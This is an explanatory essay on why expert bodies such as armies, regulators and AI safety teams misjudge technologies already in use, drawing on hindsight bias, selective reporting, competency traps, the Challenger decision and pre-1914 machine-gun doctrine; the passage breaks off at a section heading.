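# Why expert communities misjudge the effects of technologies already deployed

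## What it means to misjudge a technology already in use

An expert community misjudges a technology when the people whose job is to assess it believe something false about its effects. The community might be a weapons bureau, an industry's scientists, a regulator, or the safety staff of an AI company. Once a technology has been fielded, sold or released, evidence of its effects exists somewhere, such as in crash reports, patients' records, or complaints from the soldiers who carry it. If the experts are still wrong, something has kept them from learning from that evidence. Failed forecasts about inventions that nobody has built or sold yet are easy to forgive, because nobody can inspect effects that have not happened.

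Armies, manufacturers, doctors and regulators have all misjudged technologies already in use. They have credited technologies with benefits that never arrived and missed harms that others could see. They have also dismissed useful tools and restricted safe ones. The usual explanations are missing feedback (the people judging never see the effects), organizational incentives (experts have too much to lose by reaching or reporting some conclusions) and doctrinal lock-in (experts interpret new evidence to fit what they already teach). AI companies and governments now have to judge AI systems that people already use, and any of these three problems could affect them too.

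### Three separate beliefs

"It works" can refer to the device itself, to what happens when ordinary people use it, or to what changes around it once many people do. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts AI safety tests along these lines. Capability tests examine the system in isolation, such as whether a chatbot makes factual errors. Tests of human interaction examine people using it, such as whether readers believe the errors and whether a label helps. Tests of systemic impact examine society, the economy or the environment, such as whether trust in the news has fallen. A bad capability result is an early warning, but it cannot establish harm, because harm depends on who uses the system and for what. Some effects appear only at large scale, and some are too small to detect in any one person's use.

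When Weidinger and colleagues gathered the safety evaluations they knew of in October 2023, most tested capability, and tests of the other two kinds were rare. That count is now old, but the scheme is still current, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) restates it for newer models.

Medicine distinguishes a treatment's efficacy from its effectiveness. *Tempering implementation optimism* explains that efficacy is whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions, with selected patients and close supervision. Effectiveness is whether it works in practice, where patients have other illnesses and doctors watch them less closely. *When Pills Get a Pass and Lifestyle Treatments Don't* calls the difference the implementation gap.

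An invented case shows how experts can be right in two of the three beliefs and wrong in the third. A county has 440 road bridges and fits 40 of them with a sensor that lights a sign when ice forms. The county's engineers test the sensor and find that it detects ice 98 times out of 100. They also count crashes on the 40 bridges, which fall from 60 a winter to 30 because drivers who see the lit sign slow down. But drivers also learn to treat any bridge without a lit sign as safe, including the 400 that have no sign, and crashes on those 400 rise from 200 a winter to 250. Total crashes therefore rise from 260 to 280. The engineers are right that the sensor detects ice and that it reduced crashes on the 40 bridges, but wrong that it made the county's roads safer.

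The police have a file on every one of those crashes, and nobody hid them from the engineers. But the increase comes to one extra crash per bridge every eight winters, which no local road crew would notice. The engineers could as easily have underrated their device. If the sensors' temperature readings had let the county send its gritting lorries where they were needed, and crashes had fallen everywhere, a count of only the 40 bridges would have missed the benefit elsewhere.

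### From an effect to a change in practice

Five things have to happen for evidence to correct a belief and change practice. The technology must have an effect. Someone must observe the effect and connect it with the technology. That person must report it. The people who judge the technology must believe the report, and their new belief must change what the organization does.

Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, describe such steps as filters, each of which loses cases. Before an injury can enter the US government's annual survey, a worker has to notice it, connect it with the job, decide that reporting is worth the risk, and tell a supervisor. The supervisor has to accept that the problem is real and log it, and that log has to be in the survey's sample. One study they cite covered 98 employees at several industrial plants. More than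 85% had a work-related injury or illness, and 30% had lost time or faced restrictions because of one, but fewer than 5% had officially reported anything.

Losses like these multiply, so four steps that each pass half the cases let through only one in sixteen. The cases that get through also overrepresent severe injuries, which pass more easily than mild ones. Official counts can differ greatly as a result. *Spatial Discrepancies Between Health and Social Security Reports* cites two Brazilian government systems that recorded yearly averages of 170,429 and 651,341 work-related injuries and illnesses over the same period.

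Under-reporting is the share of real harmful events that never enter a reporting system. Selective reporting is a wider problem: people judging a technology hear about its good and bad outcomes at different rates. Even a complete count must be divided by a denominator, the total number of uses, to give a rate. In the invented county, 250 crashes on 400 bridges is a lower rate per bridge than 30 crashes on 40.

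The three suspected causes act at different points along this path, with some overlap:

- **Missing feedback** mostly acts early. Nobody observes the effects, or nobody passes them on, or they arrive too late or too mixed with other causes to correct a belief. That is the county's whole trouble. It is also common in medicine: Azaroff and colleagues cite a review of 67 asthma patients' charts in which 14 cases were work-related, and the treating doctors had noted work-related symptoms in none of the 14.
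- **Organizational incentives** are rewards and penalties, for people or for the whole body, that make some conclusions costly to reach or report. They act most obviously on reporting. In 1987 the US National Academy of Sciences found serious and wilful under-reporting of injuries at several of the country's largest corporations, which wanted to avoid inspections and graded supervisors on low injury rates. Incentives can also stop an organization from acting on a report that everyone in it believes.
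- **Doctrinal lock-in** acts mainly where a report meets its reader. A doctrine is an organization's official teaching on how its tools are to be used and what they achieve. Once training, careers and equipment have grown up around it, people tend to read new evidence so that it fits. Advocates of a policy, as Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, observe, are inclined to take its failure as a sign that nobody pursued it vigorously enough. Doctrine also affects what people think to look for in the first place.

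The three causes can also reinforce one another. At the plants with the 5% reporting rate, workers feared discipline or a reputation for complaining, and the company had a goal of no reported injuries and rewarded low counts. Such incentives cut off feedback. The low count then supports what managers already taught about their plant's safety, and an outsider could attribute their mistaken confidence to any of the three.

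One way to distinguish between poor feedback, incentives and lock-in is to ask how the experts would respond to the missing evidence. If they would quickly change their minds, the problem was feedback. If they would accept the evidence privately but keep quiet, incentives are a likely cause. If they would sincerely explain it away, lock-in is the most likely explanation. Sometimes a measurement that nobody can ignore does arrive late, and their actual response can be examined, but the surviving record is often too thin to show which cause was at work.

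### What counts as a misjudgement

Calling a belief a misjudgement takes answers to four questions.

1. *What did the community believe?* A dated document is the best evidence. Memories are much worse.
2. *What evidence was available at the time, and to whom?* A fact in another department's files was available to the organization but perhaps not to its experts.
3. *What did later measurement show?* A self-report, meaning a user's or organization's own estimate of an effect, does not settle this, since the estimate may be the very thing in doubt.
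4. *In which direction did the error run?* Overrating a benefit and underrating a harm both leave a technology in too much use. The opposite errors leave it in too little. They include the false alarm, a warning or restriction that later evidence shows was not needed.

A bad outcome is not enough to answer any of these questions. Experts who put the chance of a failure at one in ten may have been exactly right, even if the failure then happened.

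### Knowing how the story ends

The question about evidence available at the time is the hardest to answer fairly, because whoever asks it already knows the outcome. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines the bias as seeing an event, once its outcome is known, as easier to predict than it was. It distinguishes three forms: misremembering one's own forecast, feeling that the event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. All three can affect an inquiry into a failed device. A retired engineer may remember doubts he never had, investigators may conclude that the failure was inevitable, and readers may believe they could have predicted it.

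In the classic 1975 experiment, described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of the original paper), students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the real one, and most of these sentences were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read of an outcome gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When Fischhoff asked another group to answer as though they did not know the outcome, the gap was still 9.2 points.

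The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students read in the account that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, a warning memo in a company's files looks important to someone who knows that the product failed, but the person who received it may have seen it as one memo among hundreds.

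The size of the effect in any given task is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's result, of which one succeeded, with 890 participants, and two failed. But Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on the bias, and it also appears among professionals doing their own kind of work. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, asked 191 Dutch doctors to rate the care in written cases, and randomly varied what the doctors learned about the result. For a patient with abdominal pain, 84% of those who learned nothing about the result called the care adequate, compared with 88% of those who learned of a good result and 44% of those who learned of a bad one, although the care was identical. In a headache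 case with excellent care, the result made no difference, and Plaum and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the care is less good. If so, it is a particular problem for the study of expert error, where the conduct is rarely excellent.

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. Roese and Vohs add that considering other explanations for the outcome can reduce the bias. They also say that it is proper to use present knowledge to decide what to do next, but a mistake to use it to judge people who could not have had it. However, if a report from the time had measured the harm and reached the experts responsible, they did have the evidence, and their misjudgment should not be excused as a problem visible only in hindsight.

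### Studying only the famous failures

Expert errors become well known when they end badly, which makes the well-known cases poor evidence about causes. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gives an example from political science. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept labour under control, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth within East Asia, but only 7% across the developing world. In that larger group, more repression went with slightly slower growth, and slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones.

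Even if ten notorious misjudgements all involved rigid doctrine, worries about careers and lost reports, organizations that judged their technologies well may have had just as much of each. A famous failure can show how a mechanism worked in one case, sometimes in great detail, but not how often it leads to error.

The selection probably also distorts which kind of error appears more common. When experts ignore a harm, it leaves victims, lawsuits and an inquiry, while a false alarm may leave only a product that nobody bought. In business the skew can be reversed. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* points out that the firms available for study are the survivors, so observers miss the failures and draw false lessons from success.

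This criticism has limits. *Insights and Pitfalls* argues that disputes over selection bias are often confused about what the outcome is and what the right comparison would be. A collection of errors can't show why experts err at all, because it has no correct judgments to compare them with, but it may serve quite well for studying why one error lasted two years and another twenty. Geddes accepts that cases selected by outcome can still be used to explain differences among those cases.

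No kind of evidence deals with both problems completely.

| Evidence | Hindsight | Choosing cases by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Theories of learning | Yield predictions that a later case can contradict | Cover successes and failures, but count neither |
| Military and industry archives | Dated papers fix what people believed and knew | Weak, since famous events attract the historians |
| Accident inquiries | Weak, since investigators start from the outcome | Weak, since without an accident there is rarely an inquiry |
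| Collections of hazard cases | Only as good as the records behind each case | Better if the collector looked for false alarms too |
| Clinical trials | Strong if researchers fix the measure beforehand | Partial, since someone chooses which treatments to test |
| Reporting systems | Dates show which reports had arrived by when | Weak without a denominator |
| AI experiments, surveys and usage logs (a provider's automatic records of use) | Strong if researchers record forecasts before measuring | Logs include ordinary uses, but usually from one provider |
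| AI companies' own accounts | Weak, since companies write them afterwards | Weak, since companies choose what to publish |
| Outside reviews, by bodies independent of the organization | Better if the review precedes any failure | Depends on what the organization lets reviewers see |

Archives allow one further check. *Predicting The Past* (2025) proposes that historians write down their assumptions and what they expect missing or classified records to contain, then compare those predictions with the documents when they surface. For example, a historian who thinks a weapons bureau ignored its own test results can record that prediction before the records are opened, and may then find evidence against it.

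## Theories of why experience fails to correct beliefs

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when a professional's intuition deserves trust. It draws on evidence that some professionals learn from experience much better than others. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit learned to detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Political experts, by contrast, forecast long-term events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, but the two agreed on most of the answer.

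### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings something to mind from memory, and that memory supplies the answer. This works only if the cues have a stable relationship to what happens next and the person has had a chance to learn that relationship through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A fire commander meets both conditions, because a building about to collapse probably gives some sign of it, and the collapse soon follows. A stock trader lacks reliable cues, because any public sign that a share was about to rise would already have raised its price.

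Experts can learn the wrong lesson even from prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands, so he gave them the disease and each new case seemed to confirm his skill at diagnosis.

Professionals are also more skilled at some parts of their work than others, and they find it difficult to tell where their skill ends. An auditor may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. A pilot learns within seconds how an aircraft responds to the controls, but may fly for a whole career without learning whether that type of aircraft has a rare fatal fault. If Kahneman and Klein are right, people who handle a device superbly should still make mistakes about its slow or indirect effects.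 They should also be as confident about those effects as they are about handling the device, because confidence depends largely on whether the available information is consistent, and weak information can be very consistent when it is repetitive.

One of Kahneman's own experiences fits the theory badly. As a young man, he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The training school sent back statistics showing that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but even with this feedback, his sense of understanding each candidate was as strong as before.

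The theory can also become circular. Kahneman and Klein infer from the political experts' consistent failure that long-term political forecasting is impossible. But if the evidence that the cues are poor is that the experts failed, the theory has not explained why they failed. One independent check is to give a statistical formula the same information. In a review of 136 such comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, the formula beat the professionals in 63, did about as well in 65 and did worse in 8. Where the formula did better, the information contained a learnable pattern that the professionals were not fully using.

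### Seeing only the outcomes of one's own choices

People usually see the results of the options they choose but never learn what would have happened with the options they rejected. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth showed in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978) how this can make people more confident even when they have no skill at choosing.

Suppose a procurement board chooses 20 of 100 devices, 70 of which would work well, and its judgement is no better than chance. About 14 of the 20 will work. The board sees a 70% success rate, and each new round of purchases adds to its list of successes. It also rejected about 56 devices that would have worked, but nobody built them. If the chosen devices then get extra money and training, perhaps 17 of the 20 will succeed, and the board will credit its own judgement.

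That mechanism makes people overrate their judgement, and a related one makes them underrate things they have given up. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They offer it as an alternative to the usual view that organizations resist change because they dislike risk.

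The effect appears in a simple model. Many users try a new tool whose true value is 0, meaning it is exactly as good as what they have now. Each trial's result is a random draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A user whose first result is below 0 stops and takes that result as their estimate of the tool's value. Everyone else tries once more and averages the two results.

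- Half the users start badly. Their first results average about −0.8, and they never learn anything more.
- The other half start well, with first results that average about +0.8. Their second results average 0, which brings their mean belief down to about +0.4.
- The mean belief of all users is therefore half of −0.8 plus half of +0.4, or about −0.2.

Although no trial was biased and nobody reasoned badly, 62.5% of users end up thinking the tool is worse than it is. Users who get lucky on the first trial try the tool again, which tends to correct their impression, but those who get unlucky stop there and never find out that their result was unrepresentative.

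Users can underestimate a technology even if they only use it less after bad results and don't stop completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which learners start with two trials, then take ten more if the average is good but only one more if it is bad. Their mean belief is −0.141, although the true mean is 0. If the standard deviation of the outcomes is five times as large, so is the bias, which suggests that users will underestimate erratic early versions of a technology the most.

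The direction of the error depends on what prompts people to run more trials. Denrell proves that people who test more after bad results will, on average, overestimate what they are testing, because they leave lucky early results unchecked. A regulator that investigates products with poor early records and leaves the promising ones alone will therefore tend to overrate the products it regulates.

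More careful reasoning only partly solves the problem. Denrell also considers ideal Bayesian learners, who know the range of values a tool might have and give small samples less weight. In his simulations, between 53% and 58% of them still end up pessimistic, depending on how variable the results are. Their beliefs are right on average because the optimists, though fewer, are further from zero. Some of this error is worth accepting, since it would be wasteful to keep testing everything that starts badly.

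Denrell reports good experimental support for the effect in individuals. How much it affects whole professions is less clear. A hospital that abandons a device can still learn from another hospital that kept it, and the bias fades as trials accumulate. The bias should be strongest where one organization decides for everyone.

### Reports that arrive unevenly

In the hot stove model, evidence is missing because the trials that would have produced it never took place, whereas with selective reporting the evidence exists but the person judging receives a skewed share of it.

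Suppose people use a device 1,000 times and it fails half the time. If they report 10% of the failures and 80% of the successes, someone judging the device from these reports would see 50 failures and 400 successes. The device would appear to fail about 11% of the time, though it actually fails 50% of the time. If people instead reported 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes, it would appear to fail about 89% of the time.

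The arithmetic is easier to see in odds. The true odds of failure are 1 to 1. A failure is one-eighth as likely as a success to produce a report, so the odds among reports are 1 to 8. Only the ratio of the two reporting rates matters, which has some awkward consequences:

- Collecting more reports does not help. If 100,000 uses produced 45,000 reports at the same two rates, failures would still make up 11% of them, and the judge would feel much surer of the wrong figure.
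- A change in reporting can look like a change in the device. If an awareness campaign raises the reporting of failures from 10% to 20%, failures rise from 11% of reports to 20%, although the device is exactly as bad as before.
- A judge who knew the ratio could undo the distortion by multiplying the reported odds by eight. In practice judges rarely know it. They can find out by checking a random sample of uses, reported or not.

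A random sample would also show whether selective reporting caused the error. If the sample gives the same failure rate as the reports, something else misled the judge. The equivalent test for the hot stove effect is to try the abandoned tool again, because old records contain no results from after its use stopped.

### Skill with the old method

Even a fair, fully reported trial can mislead when the users have years of practice with one method and days with another. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. An organization learns which methods work best while also getting better at the ones it uses. Good results with an inferior method lead the organization to practice it more, so it never practices the superior method enough for that method to look worthwhile.

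A formula from the study of aircraft production shows how far experience with an old method can hide the advantage of a new one. If the first airframe takes C hours of labour, the nth takes about C × n⁻ᵃ hours, where a is a constant that measures how fast the factory learns. Suppose the first airframe took 100,000 hours and every doubling of output cuts the hours per airframe by a fifth, which makes a about 0.32. The thousandth airframe then takes about 10,800 hours. Now suppose a new method takes 40% fewer hours than the old one at the same level of practice. Its first airframe takes 60,000 hours, more than five times as long as the factory's current work, and its hundredth still takes about 13,600. The new method needs about 205 airframes to match the old method's thousandth, so a manager who runs a trial of 100 will reject it even though the trial's figures are accurate.

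New trials would correct the users whom bad luck misleads in the hot stove model, but they would not reveal a competency trap. A hundred factories could each run the same short trial and reach the same wrong answer. A fair test would compare people with equal practice in each method, or beginners. Levitt and March add that the trap is less likely when the new method is far better or when people learn it quickly. They also warn that learning quickly which method to choose can worsen the problem, because an organization then settles on one before it has become good at the alternatives.

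When times are so good that almost any method would work, an organization credits the method it happens to be using. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning. The organization sincerely believes its method worked, but another method would have produced much the same results. It can correct the error by comparing its results with those of an organization that used a different method.

### Technical lock-in

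A competency trap can catch a single organization, but a whole market can settle on a technology in a similar way when many users depend on one another, as the economist W. Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s. For example, people might choose between technologies A and B one at a time. Half of them naturally prefer A, valuing it at 10 and B at 8, and the other half have the reverse preference. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for later buyers, because there are more spare parts, trained workers or people to exchange files with. If chance puts A ahead by more than 20 buyers, even people who prefer B do better to buy A, and everybody does from then on. B could have won if the buyers had arrived in a different order.

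Nobody in this model believes anything false, and each buyer correctly chooses what is best at the time, which distinguishes technical lock-in from doctrinal lock-in. An inferior technology's survival therefore does not show that experts misjudged it. They may know that it is inferior and that switching would cost too much.

In 1985, the economic historian Paul David gave the idea its most famous example, the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. David cited US Navy experiments in which August Dvorak's rival layout was so much faster that it repaid the cost of retraining within about ten days.

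The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy experiments were badly controlled and noted signs that Dvorak himself had been involved. A more careful government trial in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. In later work, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that lock-in is a real economic failure only when a better option was known or knowable and switching would have been worth the cost. They thought proven cases were very hard to find.

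Their criticism of the keyboard story is strong. It means that anyone who claims lock-in has to show that the alternative was better, using evidence that did not come from the alternative's inventor. It does not refute Arthur's model, which shows that a market can settle on the worse technology but not how often this happens.

Doctrinal lock-in needs its own explanation, and Levitt and March come closest to one in their account of the shared stories through which members of an organization understand its past. Members can change their daily procedures without giving up these stories, and can fit most outcomes into them. Theories of military doctrine apply the same idea to armies. New leaders tend to judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did, so if stories are protecting a belief, it should change when the leadership changes, even without new evidence. However, incentives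 could produce the same pattern, because new leaders have no reason to defend decisions they did not make.

### Learning from very few events

Some of the most important effects of a technology are too rare for anyone to learn about by trial and error. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) observes that organizations in aviation and nuclear power investigate accidents in great detail but have few to investigate. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) ask how organizations learn from so few events.

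One approach is to learn more from each event. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) recommends treating an accident as a detailed story instead of a single data point, breaking it into many smaller events and asking people with different expertise to interpret it. Another approach is to study what nearly happened. Levitt and March call the results hypothetical histories and warn that they introduce errors of their own.

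When two aircraft almost collide, the near miss can be read as proof that the safeguards work or as evidence that a collision is likely. Georgetown University makes this point about near misses in its account of a study of airlines. The hot stove effect and selective reporting push beliefs in a predictable direction, but a shortage of events mostly leaves room for disagreement, so groups with different jobs will interpret the same incident differently. March and colleagues point out that organizations need to agree on an interpretation as well as get it right, and they can agree on one that is wrong.

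### Normalization of deviance

Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known account of people growing used to warnings. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Its booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. The company's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and Challenger launched at 36°F.

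Vaughan, a sociologist, was looking for a case of organizational misconduct and thought the Challenger disaster was one, because the official report seemed to describe managers who knew the danger and gambled. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she changed her mind when she read the original documents in the National Archives and found that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure for making decisions.

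*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, reissued in 2015) describes how engineers came to accept O-ring damage in small steps. A shuttle came back with unexpected damage to an O-ring. Engineers analysed the damage, made a fix and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The shuttle flew again and returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. They then came to expect the damage they had accepted, and compared the next problem with this new standard instead of the original design. They relied heavily on safe returns as evidence because nobody could observe the O-rings during flight.

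The safe return of all 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last should have carried much less weight as evidence of safety. If each had carried a 1 in 25 risk of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of all 24 returning safely. Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* recounts that Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, compared the reasoning to playing Russian roulette and assuming that because the gun did not go off, it must be safe to pull the trigger again.

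Documents from the years before 1986 seem to support Vaughan's theory over the theory that managers were reckless. Managers who were knowingly gambling would have had reason to hide problems or express their doubts only in private. People who had come to see the damage as normal would have discussed it openly and approved it through the usual channels.

The evidence supports Diane Vaughan's normalization account less well for the night before the Challenger launch. The engineers who objected had not come to regard a launch in such cold as normal, and they lost the argument to people with more authority. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the launch decision was an exercise of organizational power, which Vaughan had mistaken for an effect of culture. The two accounts may apply to different periods, with normalization explaining why NASA was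 still flying with the flawed joint in 1986 and power explaining why it launched that particular morning.

Missing feedback also contributed to the decision to launch Challenger. Columbia Magazine attributes the engineers' failure to stop the launch partly to a lack of data, but they had more data than they used. The commission found that participants had looked for an effect of temperature only among the flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear pattern. The link between cold and damage is clear once the flights without damage are included. O-rings suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

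In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. The investigators' report echoed Vaughan's findings about Challenger. This gives her theory some support, but the evidence is weaker because she took part in the investigation.

### Explaining any failure afterwards

Before Vaughan's book, the leading explanation of Challenger was groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubt. Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster* describes how social scientists compared the launch decision with the psychologist Irving Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink and found significant similarities. Groupthink, reckless management, normalization, the power of managers over engineers and a badly chosen set of data have all served as explanations of the same decision. Some of these explanations can be true together. But if a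 theory fits every disaster this easily, its fit with any one of them is weak evidence for it.

Of these theories, Vaughan's normalization of deviance is the hardest to apply without hindsight. Engineers often relax a limit after experience suggests that it was too strict, and they are often right. If an accident follows, the same decision looks like deviance. To be useful, the theory needs a way to identify bad relaxations before the outcome is known, perhaps by asking whether anyone had tested the new limit or had only used it without an accident.

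Each theory becomes more useful once its supporters agree on what would count against it.

| Theory | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Conditions for expertise | Experts with reliable cues and prompt feedback are wrong as often as experts without them |
| Hot stove effect | New trials of abandoned tools go as badly as the first ones did |
| Selective reporting | A random sample of uses has the same failure rate as the reports |
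| Competency trap | People with equal practice in both methods still do better with the old one |
| Technical lock-in | Users keep the old technology even when switching costs them almost nothing |
| Doctrinal lock-in | The same leaders change their minds soon after contrary evidence arrives |
| Normalization of deviance | Files from the time show people hiding a problem they privately thought unacceptable |

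Researchers can run new trials of a technology that is still in use, or sample its uses at random, but historians studying weapons that armies retired generations ago have to rely on whatever tests, complaints and letters were left behind.

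## Military records on machine guns, bombing and the Mark 14 torpedo

Military records are useful for studying expert error because manuals show what armed forces believed about a weapon, accounts show how many they bought, and wars eventually test those beliefs. Three of the best-documented mistakes have different apparent causes, each of which explains only part of the mistake. Armies seem to have underrated machine guns before 1914 because of doctrine. British bomber crews missed their targets in 1940 and 1941 without knowing it because they lacked feedback. The bureau responsible for the American Mark 14 seems to have denied the torpedo's faults to protect itself.

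### Machine guns before 1914

Richard Gatling invented the first practical machine gun in 1862, and by 1884 Hiram Maxim had built one that reloaded automatically. Armies therefore had decades to learn how to use the weapon before the First World War. Kenda (2005), in *Lessons Learned From the Use of the Machine Gun*, a thesis for the US Army's staff college, argues that the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 should have taught them. That war ended less than ten years before 1914, and both sides were large modern armies with machine guns. Most of the countries that later fought in the First World War sent observers, who kept meticulous records. Kenda concludes that the Russian, British, French, German and American armies generally failed to apply what they had seen and were completely surprised by the weapon's effect in the next war.

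In the traditional account, generals failed to recognise the obvious effects of the machine gun. Kenda summarises the version in the historian John Ellis's *The Social History of the Machine Gun* (1975), in which officers believed that men, not machines, decided battles, and would not accept that a mechanical device had ended the cavalry charge and the bayonet attack. Kenda points out, however, that Ellis used no primary sources on the Russo-Japanese War.

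Other historians, notably Michael Howard in the 1980s, think the generals understood firepower quite well. They had read about thousands of Japanese soldiers dying in attacks on Russian trenches at Port Arthur, and they expected terrible losses in any future attack. But they had also read that the Japanese took Port Arthur and won the war. Many concluded that infantry could still cross ground swept by bullets if it had enough discipline, numbers and willingness to die. On this account, the generals believed the observers' reports but drew the wrong lesson from them. They took the Japanese victory as proof of what morale could do, although Russia's poor leadership and long supply line might also have explained it.

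The armies' purchases fit Howard's account better than Ellis's. By 1914 the British, French, German and Russian armies each had about two machine guns for every infantry battalion of roughly a thousand men. This suggests that they thought the weapon useful but did not expect it to dominate the battlefield. Cost also limited purchases. In 1909 the British Army's School of Musketry asked for six guns per battalion, but the War Office refused because they were too expensive, so the school taught riflemen to shoot faster instead.

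The US Army unintentionally gave its early machine guns an unfair trial. The firearms history website Forgotten Weapons describes the findings of David Armstrong's *Bullets and Bureaucrats*, a study of the army's machine guns from 1861 to 1916. The early guns were so heavy that the army mounted them on artillery carriages, and officers then judged them as artillery. They compared badly with cannon firing canister, a tin of small balls that spread like shot. The army sent many of the guns to forts, where soldiers stored them carefully and had almost no ammunition to practise with. The result was a competency trap, in which nobody became good enough with the guns to show what they could do.

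Armstrong found that reports from American observers in Manchuria did not change the War Department's position on machine guns. Kenda lists the objections that remained: the guns used too much ammunition, hit little for each round fired, broke down, and were hard to aim because crews could not easily judge the range. These defects were real, and an official who weighed them against the gun's successes and decided to wait was not obviously unreasonable.

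The army later made a different mistake. After a brief trial it adopted the Benet-Mercie, which was much easier to carry and quicker to get into action than the Maxim gun it already had. According to Forgotten Weapons, it realized only afterwards that the new gun was much less accurate at long range and fired more slowly. When it finally chose the British Vickers gun, it couldn't get any from England because of the war in Europe. American troops arrived in France with a few Benet-Mercies and practically no training.

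All these decisions look worse in hindsight because the machine gun has become a symbol of the First World War, but artillery killed more soldiers than machine guns. An army that spent its money on howitzers in 1910 may have been better prepared than one that spent it on Maxim guns.

### Three theories of military change

Political scientists have proposed several explanations of why armies change their doctrine or fail to. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, traces the field to Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. Posen argued that armies left alone tend to stagnate, and that they change when powerful outsiders, usually politicians alarmed by a foreign threat, work with mavericks inside. Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), argued that change comes from within the service, when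 a group of officers wins support for a new idea of how to win the next war and senior officers then create a promotion path for younger ones who practise it. Jack Snyder, writing about 1914 in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), argued that armies favour attack partly because it justifies larger forces, gives generals more independence from politicians, and lets them plan a war on their own terms.

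Posen's theory predicts that politicians would have pushed for a better doctrine as war came closer. French politicians did intervene in 1911, during a crisis with Germany, but with the opposite result. General Victor Michel, the army's designated wartime commander, had proposed a more defensive plan that relied heavily on reservists. The army's senior generals rejected it, and the war minister replaced him with Joseph Joffre, who wanted to attack. Posen could reply that attacking suited France's foreign policy, because its ally Russia would attack Germany from the east. If so, outside pressure can explain why a doctrine changes, but it doesn't explain why the new doctrine would be more accurate.

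Rosen's theory explains the years of peace better. Before 1914, a British infantry officer who specialised in machine guns had no separate branch in which to be promoted. The army created one, the Machine Gun Corps, in October 1915, after a year of fighting had already convinced it that it needed more guns. At least in this case, the new career path resulted from the change in belief rather than causing it.

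Michel's dismissal fits Snyder's theory best, because a plan built on reservists threatened the standing of the regular army. But a preference for attacking does not by itself explain why an army would buy few machine guns. The German army planned a huge offensive and still grouped its machine guns into companies of six, so that a regiment could concentrate them where it needed them. Snyder's theory explains why generals wanted to believe that attacks would succeed, but not how they could believe it after reading about Port Arthur.

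Doctrinal lock-in adds most to the explanation here. Battle corrected the two beliefs at very different speeds. The British Army doubled its allowance to four machine guns per battalion by early 1915, within about six months of its first battles. Faith in the attack lasted much longer, and Joffre kept launching offensives throughout 1915 despite heavy losses. Admitting that they needed more guns required the generals to give up very little, whereas abandoning the attack would have meant giving up most of what they had trained their armies to do.

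### Armies that bet too much on a new weapon

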